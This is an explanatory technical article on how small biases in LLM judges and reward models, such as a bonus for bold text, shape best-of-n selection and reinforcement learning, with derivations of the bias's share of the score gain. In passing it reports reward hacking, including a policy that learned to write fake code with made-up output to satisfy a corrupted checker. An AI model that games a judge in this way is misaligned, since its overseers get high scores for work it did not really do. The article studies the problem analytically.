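# How a small judge bias comes to dominate selection when the biased feature is cheap to vary

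## What does it mean for a judge's score to be quality plus a small bias?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, need to grade far more answers than people could read. A script can grade some of them by comparing a sum with the answer key or running a program against its tests. Essays, advice and most conversation have no answer key, so developers use another model to grade them. A judge is any model that scores answers. One common type is the reward model, a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers until it gives the higher number to the one people preferred. Another type is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that asks for a grade. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys both types and lists judges' preferences for length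 and position among the causes of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well.

A judge can rank finished systems on a leaderboard, pick the best of several answers before a user sees one, or supply the reward in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges both to pick answers and to train models, and found that more accurate judgments did not always produce better models. Large developers also use judges in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese laboratory's model, describes replacing reward models that output a single number with a language-model judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and using training data built around rubrics (lists of grading criteria). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in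 the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though developers document these practices only in part.

### Selecting and training on a score

The policy is the language model that produces the answers, and the starting policy is its state before any selection or training. The simplest way to use a judge's score is best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt from the starting policy, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of the final answers without changing the model.

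KL divergence measures, in nats, how far that distribution has moved. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is now than under the starting policy. It is zero if nothing has changed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which earlier papers had given as its exact value. Sixteen draws move the distribution by at most 1.84 nats, and a thousand draws by at most 5.91.

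Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the above-average answers likelier and the rest less likely. Training repeats this over many prompts. (GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each answer's distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the scores without reordering them.) Left alone, the process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers often subtract a penalty for drift. Training then maximises

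average score − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The number λ is the optimisation strength. A large λ means a weak penalty and a strong push toward high scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the standard solution to this problem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(λ × score), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 148 at λ = 5. Shapira and colleagues write β for λ, whereas Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, uses β for the inverse of λ.

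Real training only approximates this solution. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and for Kimi K2 through K3 omit the KL penalty. Without that penalty, λ has no fixed value, and the exponential formula is at best a rough description of how far training has gone.

### The additive model

Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten and adds 0.1 points for every phrase in bold. An answer worth 7.0 with four bold phrases scores 7.4. An answer worth 7.2 in plain text scores 7.2, and loses. In symbols,

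S = Q + bF,

where S is the score, Q is quality (what the judge is meant to measure, in score points), F is the bias feature (here the number of bold phrases) and b is the bias weight, the points the judge adds per unit of the feature.

The size of b alone doesn't determine whether a bias is small, because b depends on the feature's units. Counting bold words instead of bold phrases, for example, would shrink it. The bias is small if bσ_F is small compared with σ_Q, where σ_F and σ_Q are the standard deviations of the feature and of quality among answers to the same prompt. If b is 0.1, quality varies by about one point, and the number of bold phrases varies by about two, then bσ_F is about 0.2 and σ_Q is about 1, so the bias is small.

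Published papers use similar equations. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits a reward model's output into an underlying reward and a bias term that depends on a characteristic such as length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, so that their sum predicts which of two answers GPT-4 rated higher. To isolate the bias, they remove the bold from answers that contain it and have judges compare the two versions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses pairs that should tie, including markdown against plain prose.

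When two answers tie on quality, even a tiny bonus decides between them if the judge is consistent enough. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but a small b could produce that rate. A lopsided win rate on tied pairs shows the sign of b, but not its size relative to the quality differences between ordinary answers, and selection depends on that relative size.

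One of the equation's three assumptions is that the bonus adds to quality, so a bold phrase raises the score of a poor answer as much as that of a good one. This assumption would fail for a judge that rewarded formatting only in answers it already found convincing.

The next assumption is that the feature is independent of quality among the starting policy's answers to a given prompt. This is probably the most fragile of the three, since a policy that organises its material well may also use more bold headings. It is also hard to check. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a pairwise version of the same model, where the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B depends on the quality gap plus a constant times the feature gap. They prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the two parts, because moving some of the bonus into quality leaves every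 predicted verdict unchanged. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Separating them takes outside information, such as a few trusted labels or the same content in two renderings. When the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which lay between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up, subtracting the estimated bonus removed real quality and made the rankings worse.

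Finally, b is constant, so the tenth bold phrase adds as much to the score as the first, and the amount is the same on every prompt. This can't be literally true, since nobody expects a judge to keep adding points to a page set entirely in bold. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* makes a weaker assumption, that the bias changes slowly as the feature changes. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested seven judges on questions from nine benchmarks and found that scoring bias differs by type and interacts with the subject domain. It seems safest to read b as an average slope for one judge, over one kind of prompt and a limited range of the feature.

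### Bias share and crossover

The selection gain is the average score of the selected or trained answers minus the average score of the starting policy's answers. Under the additive model it has two parts, the rise in average quality and b times the rise in the average feature. The bias share is the fraction that comes from the feature:

bias share = b × (rise in F) / [(rise in Q) + b × (rise in F)].

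The cumulative bias share covers all optimisation since the starting policy, while the marginal bias share covers only the next small increase. The invented numbers below, for the bold-text judge with b = 0.1, show how much the two can differ. The last column covers the step from the row above.

| Optimisation | Average quality | Bold phrases per answer | Selection gain | Cumulative bias share | Marginal bias share |
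|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Light | 7.0 | 4 | 1.2 | 17% | 17% |
| Medium | 7.1 | 7 | 1.6 | 31% | 75% |
| Heavy | 7.2 | 15 | 2.5 | 52% | 89% |

The crossover is the point at which the bias share passes one half. In the table, the marginal crossover falls between light and medium optimisation, and the cumulative crossover between medium and heavy. If the share starts below one half, the cumulative share can pass one half only after the marginal share has, because the cumulative share is an average of the marginal shares so far, weighted by the gain at each step. A developer who looks only at the total may therefore conclude that most of the improvement is real, even though most of the new improvement comes from bold text.

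Quality rises in every row of the example, so the answers keep improving even past the crossover, where most of the gain in score comes from bold text. The pattern depends on how the numbers level off and does not follow from the definitions alone. If quality and bold text had kept rising in the proportions of the "light" row, bold text's share would have stayed at 17% under any amount of optimisation.

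### Why comparing fixed systems is more forgiving

Suppose the same judge ranks two finished systems. Their average scores differ by the difference in quality plus b times the difference in average bold phrases per answer. If both use about five per answer, both gain half a point and the difference in scores is just the difference in quality. The worse system scores higher only if it uses the feature so much more that the extra bonus exceeds the quality gap, which is the condition Xu and colleagues derive. If the systems' quality is 7.0 and 6.8, the second needs more than two extra bold phrases per answer to score higher.

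Such flips happen, mostly between systems of similar quality. When Zhang and colleagues re-ranked eight models with a reward model corrected for bold text and lists, every model moved by one to four places. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, corrected for position, length and a judge's preference for its own provider's models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.80, so they disagreed on about one pair of systems in ten. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding by Brocai and Becker that disagreement in text ranking concentrates on pairs with small quality gaps, which limits the damage. The bonus can therefore distort a leaderboard, but the systems' habits are fixed in advance, and the error cannot exceed b times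 the difference between their habits.

Selection differs because the candidates are answers to one prompt from one policy. Some have more bold text than others, and the bonus favours those with more every time, so it doesn't cancel out. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation the average of any property of the answers changes by λ times its covariance with the score. For the bias feature, under the independence assumption, that covariance is bσ_F², which is zero only if the judge has no bias or the answers never differ in the feature. On a leaderboard the average amount of bold text is fixed, but in training the policy can keep raising it. Zhang and colleagues argue that format is usually easier to change than quality, so they expect training to amplify format biases.

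### Bias and random noise

Judges are also inconsistent, but averaging over more prompts reduces random error without reducing bias. If each score includes a random error that is independent of the answer and has a standard deviation of one point, the typical error in the average is 0.1 points over 100 prompts and 0.01 over 10,000. A bonus that gives one system a 0.1-point advantage is still 0.1 points after 10,000 prompts. As Katoch and colleagues put it, more comparisons narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

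Noise lowers the quality of best-of-n selection, because some answers win by luck and are worse on average than those a noiseless judge would have picked. But a policy can't learn to repeat that luck, since the same answer gets a new random error each time it is written. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training two small models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately corrupted checker. Random errors mostly slowed training and left final performance about the same. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write fake code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Those errors earned the full reward, so the experiment shows that a policy can learn a systematic error, but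 not that a small bonus would do the same harm. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

Tolerance of noise also has limits. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, one model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without noise, while another collapsed at 30% noise. Averaging over several judges reduces their independent noise but doesn't remove any bias they share. Judges seem to have many errors in common. By one estimate in the same survey, nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

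## How does best-of-n divide its gain between quality and bias?

Best-of-n is simple enough for an exact answer if quality and the bias feature follow convenient distributions. The most convenient is the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that, among the starting policy's answers to one prompt, Q and F are both normal and independent of each other. The score S = Q + bF is then normal too, and its variance is the sum of the variances of its two parts:

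σ_S² = σ_Q² + b²σ_F².

### The normal case

The highest of n scores lies some way above the average score. Measured in standard deviations, the expected distance depends only on n. Let e_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean zero and standard deviation one. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, computes it from the integral

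e_n = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. For quick work, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which gives 1.77 at n = 16 and 3.25 at n = 1,024. Selection therefore raises the average score by e_n σ_S.

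Only part of that rise is quality. With independent normal parts, the average quality of the answers at a given score s lies on a straight line:

average Q at score s = mean Q + (σ_Q² / σ_S²) × (s − mean S).

The slope is the covariance of Q with S, which is σ_Q² under independence, divided by the variance of S. Each extra point of score thus brings σ_Q²/σ_S² points of quality on average, whether the score is ordinary or extreme. The selected answer sits e_n σ_S points above the mean, so

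rise in quality = e_n σ_S × σ_Q²/σ_S² = e_n σ_Q²/σ_S.

The rest of the rise must come from the bonus:

b × (rise in F) = e_n b²σ_F²/σ_S.

Dividing the bonus part by the whole gain, e_n σ_S, cancels e_n and leaves

bias share = b²σ_F² / (σ_Q² + b²σ_F²).

The fraction of the gain that comes from the bias feature does not depend on n. It is the same with 1,024 answers as with 16, even though selection is much stronger. This contradicts the common intuition that stronger selection on a flawed score always increases the flaw's share of the gain.

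On average, the winner of a larger draw is a better answer than the winner of a smaller one, but it also has more bold text, and its score overstates its quality by more. In the normal case, the improvement and the overstatement grow in proportion to each other. Arbuzov derives the same overstatement for scoring errors in general and relates it to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize.

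With b = 0.2 and σ_Q = σ_F = 1, the bias share is 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%, at every n. (The bold-text judge of the previous section has the same bσ_F.) The feature's average still rises by e_n bσ_F/σ_S standard deviations, which is 0.35 at n = 16 and 0.64 at n = 1,024. A developer who tracked only the bold text would see the drift nearly double between those two values of n and might blame the judge, although 96% of the gain in score still came from quality.

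If σ_F is 5 and b is unchanged, then bσ_F = 1. The bonus then varies as much as quality does, so the share becomes 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The table shows the average rise in score points from quality and from the bonus.

| Answers drawn | e_n | Quality, σ_F = 1 | Bonus, σ_F = 1 | Quality, σ_F = 5 | Bonus, σ_F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 0.07 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
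| 1,024 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 0.13 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The judge is the same throughout the table and adds 0.2 points per unit of the feature. Only the policy's answers differ. When they vary more in the feature, best-of-n selects more for the judge's bonus and less for quality. At n = 16, the gain in quality falls from 1.73 points to 1.25.

The share rises this steeply because the feature's spread affects it in two ways. A wider spread makes the score depend more on the feature, so selection shifts the feature by more standard deviations, and each standard deviation adds more points to the score. If r stands for bσ_F/σ_Q, the share is r²/(1 + r²), which is 1% at r = 0.1, 20% at r = 0.5 and 80% at r = 2. Because r is squared, a small bias does little damage here.

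Both parts of the gain are proportional to e_n, so the marginal and cumulative bias shares are equal and don't change with n. The bias share is above one half from the second draw onward if bσ_F exceeds σ_Q, and stays below one half if bσ_F is smaller. Best-of-n on normal distributions therefore could not have produced the invented table in the previous section, where the cumulative share climbed from 17% to 52%. Averaging over many prompts doesn't change this, even if the spreads differ from prompt to prompt, because the same e_n multiplies the gain on each of them.

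Random noise in the scores also doesn't change the ratio of quality to bonus. It increases σ_S, which shrinks the rise in each by the same factor. In the first example, noise with a standard deviation of one point would cut the rise in quality at n = 16 from 1.73 to 1.24 points, and the rise in the bonus from 0.07 to 0.05.

Correlation between quality and the feature does change the share, though not its constancy. If Q and F are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

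bias share = (b²σ_F² + ρbσ_Qσ_F) / (σ_Q² + b²σ_F² + 2ρbσ_Qσ_F),

and n is still absent. With ρ = 0.3, the share in the first example is 8.6% instead of 3.8%. Some of that would be unfair to hold against the judge, because a feature that goes along with quality rises even under a perfect judge, by ρe_n standard deviations. At n = 16 that is 0.53, more than the 0.35 that the biased judge produces when the feature is independent of quality. An increase in bold text after selection is therefore weak evidence that the judge rewards bold text.

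### How well real judges fit

Under the normal model, we can also predict the fraction of the possible quality gain that a judge captures, which is easier to test than the bias share. A perfect judge would raise quality by e_n σ_Q, and the biased judge achieves σ_Q/σ_S of that. This fraction is also the correlation between score and quality among answers to one prompt, and it is 98% in the first example and 71% in the second. Landesberg (2026) derives the general version in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. If scores are normal and there are no ties, the fraction of the possible gain that a judge captures equals its within-prompt correlation with quality, at any n.

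Landesberg then tested the formula on GPT-5's choices among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so the formula predicts 27% of the possible gain, but GPT-5's choices captured 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties and says non-normal tails and uneven noise may also contribute. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied the two answers in 67% of pairs. Five other judges, run on a sample of 500 prompts, were generally closer to the formula's predictions. GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the gain, while Claude Sonnet 4 had a correlation of 0.42 and captured 48%, the largest gap among the five.

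The formula fits fairly well given how crude it is, but this is limited evidence because the correlation doesn't separate bias from noise, the four answers came from more than one policy, and a test at n = 4 alone can't show whether the fraction stays constant as n grows.

Landesberg's data also show why σ_Q and σ_F have to describe answers to a single prompt. About 81% of the variance in the reference quality scores lay between prompts, which doesn't help a judge choose among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a developer pools all the prompts, finds σ_Q = 1 and bσ_F = 0.2, and calculates a bias share of 3.8%. If 81% of that quality variance lies between prompts and the feature varies only within them, the quality variance within a prompt is 0.19, and the true bias share is 0.04/0.23, or 17%.

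### Division in proportion to variance

The straight line behind the derivation is well known in the study of reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat a reward model's score as the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and prove that for normal X and Z

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

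Here E[X | X + Z = c] is the average true reward of answers that score c. Substituting Q for X and bF for Z gives the line used above. They interpret this to mean that optimisation divides between true reward and error in proportion to their variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model for best-of-n, in which the average true reward is a fixed fraction of the average score.

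Gao and colleagues call Z noise, but the algebra is the same whether Z is a new random error in each score or a fixed preference for bold text. The difference doesn't matter in a single round of best-of-n, only once training repeats the selection.

The identity also covers any procedure that chooses among the starting policy's answers by score alone, because it relates quality to score regardless of how an answer was selected. For instance, keeping every answer above a cut-off splits the gain in the same proportions as keeping the best of 16.

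In a second version of the proof, true reward is still normal, but the error Z can have any distribution that stays within a narrow band around its mean. The formula then holds at any given score, up to a correction that shrinks faster than the variance of Z. This version covers a yes-or-no feature, such as whether an answer ends with a summary, if the judge gives it a small bonus.

Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Regressional" refers to regression toward the mean, because answers picked for their exceptional scores are, on average, less exceptional in quality. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, true reward would keep rising whenever the score rose. True reward fell in their experiments, so they conclude that there must also have been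 another effect. Arbuzov agrees that the normal model can't produce such a fall.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, need less for the same conclusion. They let quality have any distribution within fixed limits and assume only that the error is normal and independent of it. The average quality at score s then increases with s at the rate

Var(Q | S = s) / (b²σ_F²),

where the numerator is the variance in quality that remains among answers with that score. A variance can't be negative, so drawing more answers never lowers average quality. When quality is normal too, the rate is the constant σ_Q²/σ_S² from before.

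These results depend on quality and the bonus being independent. Suppose instead that quality has a standard deviation of 1, the bonus has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6, perhaps because the policy pads its weaker answers with formatting. If the two are jointly normal, best-of-16 lowers average quality by 0.22 points, and more draws lower it further. Quality falls only if the correlation ρ is below −σ_Q/(bσ_F). Since a correlation can't go below −1, a bias small enough that bσ_F doesn't exceed σ_Q can't lower average quality.

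### The exact result for any distribution

Real scores are seldom exactly normal, and best-of-n has an exact formula that doesn't need them to be. The weak-optimisation formula of Shapira and colleagues uses a feature's covariance with the score. Their theorem for best-of-n replaces the score with its quantile. Let U be the fraction of the starting policy's answers to a prompt that score no higher than a given answer, so that U is 0.5 for a median answer and close to 1 for one of the best. For any feature F,

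rise in average F = n × Cov(F, U^(n−1)),

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers.

The proof starts with the probability that a given answer wins, which is U^(n−1) because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by n U^(n−1). Weighting F by this factor gives its new average, and subtracting the old average leaves n times the covariance of F and U^(n−1). Shapira and colleagues assume that the top score is never tied and that the feature is bounded, but the result also holds for an unbounded feature, such as a normally distributed one, if the averages exist.

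Best-of-n makes a feature more common if the feature is more common among the answers with large weights, and those weights quickly concentrate on the top-ranked answers as n grows. With 16 draws, the weight is 0.0005 for a median answer, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 13.8 for one at the 99th. With 1,024 draws, the weight is 368 at the 99.9th percentile but only 0.035 at the 99th, so even an answer at the 99th percentile is much less likely to be produced than it would be without selection. Gui and colleagues note that by n = 64 about half of the selected answers come from the top 1%.

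A feature can therefore become less common under light selection and more common under heavy selection. Suppose 10% of answers contain a table, and that a fifth of those make up the top 2% of all scores while the rest make up the bottom 8%. Best-of-2 reduces the frequency of tables from 10% to 4.6%, because most answers with tables score below every answer without one. Best-of-16 raises it to 28%, and best-of-64 to 73%. The ordinary covariance between tables and scores doesn't reflect this reversal, because it gives the top of the distribution no extra weight.

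The theorem applies to quality and to the score as well as to the feature, which gives the bias share for any distribution:

bias share = b × Cov(F, U^(n−1)) / Cov(S, U^(n−1)).

Raising n shifts the weight in both covariances toward the highest scores. The share stays constant if average quality is a straight-line function of the score, because each extra point of score then contains the same proportions of quality and bonus at the top as lower down. This is true of normal distributions, and also whenever Q and bF are independent and have the same distribution, of any shape. In that second case, by symmetry, each accounts on average for half of any deviation from the mean score, so the share is 50% at every n.

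The share changes with n when the line bends. The line bends if, for example, quality has a ceiling or the bonus has a heavy tail (extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decays).

### The cost in KL divergence

The same weights, n U^(n−1), give the KL divergence of best-of-n. Averaging their logarithm over the selected answers yields

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log U among selected answers).

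If no two answers tie, that last average is −1/n, which leaves

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many draws once n is large. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) estimates that reaching 10 nats requires about 60,000 answers per prompt, and concludes that best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimisation. The expected maximum e_n also grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. It is 92% of √(2 × KL) at n = 16 and 94% at n = 1,024. In the normal case, quality and bonus both grow in proportion to e_n, so plotting them against KL instead of n doesn't change the bias share either.

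The KL divergence formula depends only on n, not on the judge. With 16 draws, both versions of the earlier example move the answers 1.84 nats from the starting policy, but quality rises by 1.73 points when σ_F = 1 and by only 1.25 when σ_F = 5. Even a judge that scored answers by bold text alone would move them just as far, as long as it never gave two answers the same score. So a developer can't tell from the KL divergence whether the answers have improved.

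With ties or repeated answers, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. For long answers, the error is usually negligible. If no single answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats at n = 1,024. For short answers, it can be large. In their example, a policy gives one of two answers with equal probability and the judge scores one higher. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.93 at n = 1,024. With 16 draws, the chance of missing the higher-scoring answer is only 1 in 65,536, so further draws barely change quality or the bias feature.

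## When does the bias's share grow as selection gets harder?

When quality is normally distributed, more draws will always eventually find a better answer. But many real tasks have a ceiling. A program can do no better than pass its tests, and a mark out of ten can't exceed ten. Once most selected answers are at the ceiling, harder selection can't raise quality much further. If it can still raise the biased feature, the bias's share of the gain grows.

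### A pass/fail example

Suppose half of the policy's answers to a prompt pass, so that Q is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The feature F is standard normal and independent of Q, and b = 0.1. Then σ_Q is 0.5 and bσ_F is 0.1, so bσ_F/σ_Q is 0.2, the same as in the normal example with a constant bias share of 3.8%.

A pass is worth ten standard deviations of the bonus, so a failing answer practically never outscores a passing one. The winner fails only if all n answers fail, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Therefore

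rise in quality = (1 − 1/2ⁿ) − 1/2 = 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ.

The bonus decides among the answers that pass. If k of them pass, the winner's F averages e_k, the expected maximum of k standard normal draws (e_1 is zero). If none pass, all n tie on quality and the winner's F averages e_n. So

rise in bonus = 0.1 × [Σ P(k pass) × e_k + P(none pass) × e_n],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n and the probabilities are binomial.

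With two draws, both answers pass a quarter of the time and both fail a quarter of the time. In those cases the winner's F averages e_2 = 0.564. In the remaining half, only one answer passes, and it wins regardless of its F, which averages zero. F therefore rises by 0.5 × 0.564 = 0.282 and the bonus by 0.028 points, while quality rises by 0.25. The bias share is 0.028/0.278, or 10%. It is already above 3.8% because half of all pairs tie on quality, which never happens when quality is normally distributed.

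With 16 draws, about eight answers pass and the bracket is 1.40, so the bias's share is 0.140/0.640, or 22%. With 1,024 draws, about 512 pass and e_512 is 3.04, so the share rises to 0.304/0.804, or 38%.

| Answers drawn | Rise in quality | Rise in bonus | Cumulative bias share | Marginal bias share (from the row above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.055 | 11% | 13% |
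| 16 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 22% | 58% |
| 64 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 29% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.500 | 0.304 | 38% | over 99.9% |

The seventh draw is the first to add more bonus from the bias (0.010 points) than quality (0.008 points). After 16 draws, only 0.000015 points of quality are left to gain, so almost everything that further selection adds to the score is bias.

The cumulative crossover is much further off. The bonus would have to rise by 0.5 points, which requires an average F of 5. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound that e_n never exceeds √(2 log n). Reaching 5 takes about four million answers to a single prompt. If b were 0.2, an average F of 2.5 would be enough, which takes about 200 answers. Few developers would draw four million answers to a prompt, though training can reach similarly high values of F with less compute.

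The pass rate matters as much as b. If 95% of answers pass, quality can gain at most 0.05 points, and the bias's cumulative share is 52% at two draws and 78% at 16. If only 5% pass, the share is still 52% at two draws, because most pairs are two failures and the bonus determines which is selected. The share then falls to 15% at 16 draws and 9% at 64, as larger samples become more likely to contain a pass, before rising again to 19% at 1,024. A ceiling on quality therefore makes the share grow only once selection has found most of the available quality. As a policy improves, more prompts will have high pass rates, so I expect the same judge bias to account for a larger share of what selection adds.

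### When the feature runs out first

A feature can also have a ceiling, as when an answer either has a closing summary or doesn't. If half of the answers have one, the bonus averages b/2 before selection and can never exceed b, so selection can add at most b/2, however hard it is. With normally distributed quality, σ_Q = 1 and b = 0.2, this limit is 0.1 points. Best-of-1,024 raises quality by about 3.2 points, so the bias's share is at most 3%, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

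If quality is also pass/fail, with b = 0.1 and half the answers passing, selection can add at most 0.5 points of quality and 0.05 of bonus, so the bias's share of the cumulative gain ends at 9%. By 16 draws, 99% of winners both pass and have the summary, so more draws can add almost nothing. A single small bonus for a yes-or-no feature can't dominate the cumulative gain unless quality barely improves. On the prompt where 95% of answers pass, the maximum gains from quality and the bonus are equal, and the bias's share ends at 50%.

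Many small bonuses can together dominate selection. If the judge rewards 20 independent habits, each present in half the answers and worth 0.1 points, the combined bonus has a standard deviation of 0.22. That is less than half of σ_Q, and the normal formula would predict a bias share of 17%. But the bonus can rise one point above its starting average, twice as much as quality can gain. Best-of-1,024 raises the bonus by 0.65 points, and the cumulative bias share is 57%. Someone who checked each habit separately would find it negligible and miss the combined effect.

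### The tail of the bonus

When quality has a ceiling and the bonus doesn't, whether harder selection still improves quality depends on how rare very large bonuses are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several cases in which a measure is the true goal (Q here) plus an independent error (bF here).

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bonus is exponential with a standard deviation of 0.1, and selection keeps every answer whose quality plus bonus exceeds a cut-off. A bonus 0.1 points larger is then always 2.7 times rarer. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of the kept answers climbs from 0.5 to 0.90, where it levels off once only the top 10% remain. Raising the cut-off further removes the same fraction of answers at every quality level, so any further gain is all bonus. The cumulative crossover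 comes at the top 0.5%, where the average bonus has also risen by 0.40 points.

When the bonus is normally distributed, each further increase in its size makes it rarer by a larger factor. A very high score is therefore more likely to come from an excellent answer with a large bonus than from a mediocre one with an enormous bonus, and average quality keeps rising slowly towards its ceiling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the case where both error and quality are normal, and follow the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers. The correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets harder. With bσ_F/σ_Q = 0.2, it is 0.98 among all answers and still 0.79 among the top 0.1%. Average quality rises in step with the score throughout, so the falling correlation isn't a sign of trouble. It falls because the selected scores lie closer together, which makes differences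 between them less informative about quality.

With a power-law bonus, whose extreme values are far more common, the correlation can turn negative. To clear a high cut-off, a poor answer needs a larger bonus than a good one does. The average amount by which a power-law bonus exceeds the required minimum is proportional to that minimum, so poor answers that get through tend to score higher than good ones. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for evenly spread quality, average quality first rises as selection gets harder, then drops sharply and ends where it started, even though the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of quality's. While quality falls, the marginal bias share exceeds 100% because the score is still rising.

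Their strict rule of thumb is that when the error has a long tail, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than the error's spread divided by the spread in quality. For a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99, that fraction is 14%, or roughly best-of-7. The rule would be far too strict for a normally distributed bonus.

If quality and the judge's error both have power-law tails, the one with the heavier tail mostly determines the highest scores. When the error has the lighter tail, the judge's highest scores are a very reliable guide to quality.

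Gui and colleagues cover these cases with one theorem for quality with a ceiling. The result depends on how much rarer a slightly larger error is than a smaller one, far out in the tail. If the larger error's relative rarity grows without limit, as for normal error, top scores come from top quality. If it settles at a constant, as for exponential tails, quality levels off. If the two errors approach equal likelihood, an extreme score carries no information about quality, and average quality returns to its starting value.

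How soon quality begins to decline depends on the tail of the error distribution. Gui and colleagues calculated the best number of draws, n, for pass/fail quality when half the answers pass and the error scale is one or three times the gap between pass and fail. For Student-t errors, which are bell-shaped with power-law tails, the best n was 5 at one degree of freedom (a very heavy tail), 11 at three, and 22 to 24 at five. A smaller bias would raise the correlation between score and quality. In their simulations, a higher correlation delayed and softened the decline but didn't remove it.

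*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that under best-of-n, the selected score grows no faster than a power of log n for a class of score distributions whose tails are heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law.

### Do real judges have heavy tails?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar two-case result without assuming a ceiling on quality. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the cut-off rises, the average quality of candidates scoring above it returns to the average for all candidates, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit.

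Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Writing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points and added 13 nats of KL divergence. They conclude that the reward models seem to be light-tailed.

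These tests measure the tail of the score, but the theorems are about the tail of the error. If quality is bounded, a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error, because subtracting a bounded quantity can't make a light tail heavy. Without a bound, heavy tails in quality and error could in principle cancel in the score, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely.

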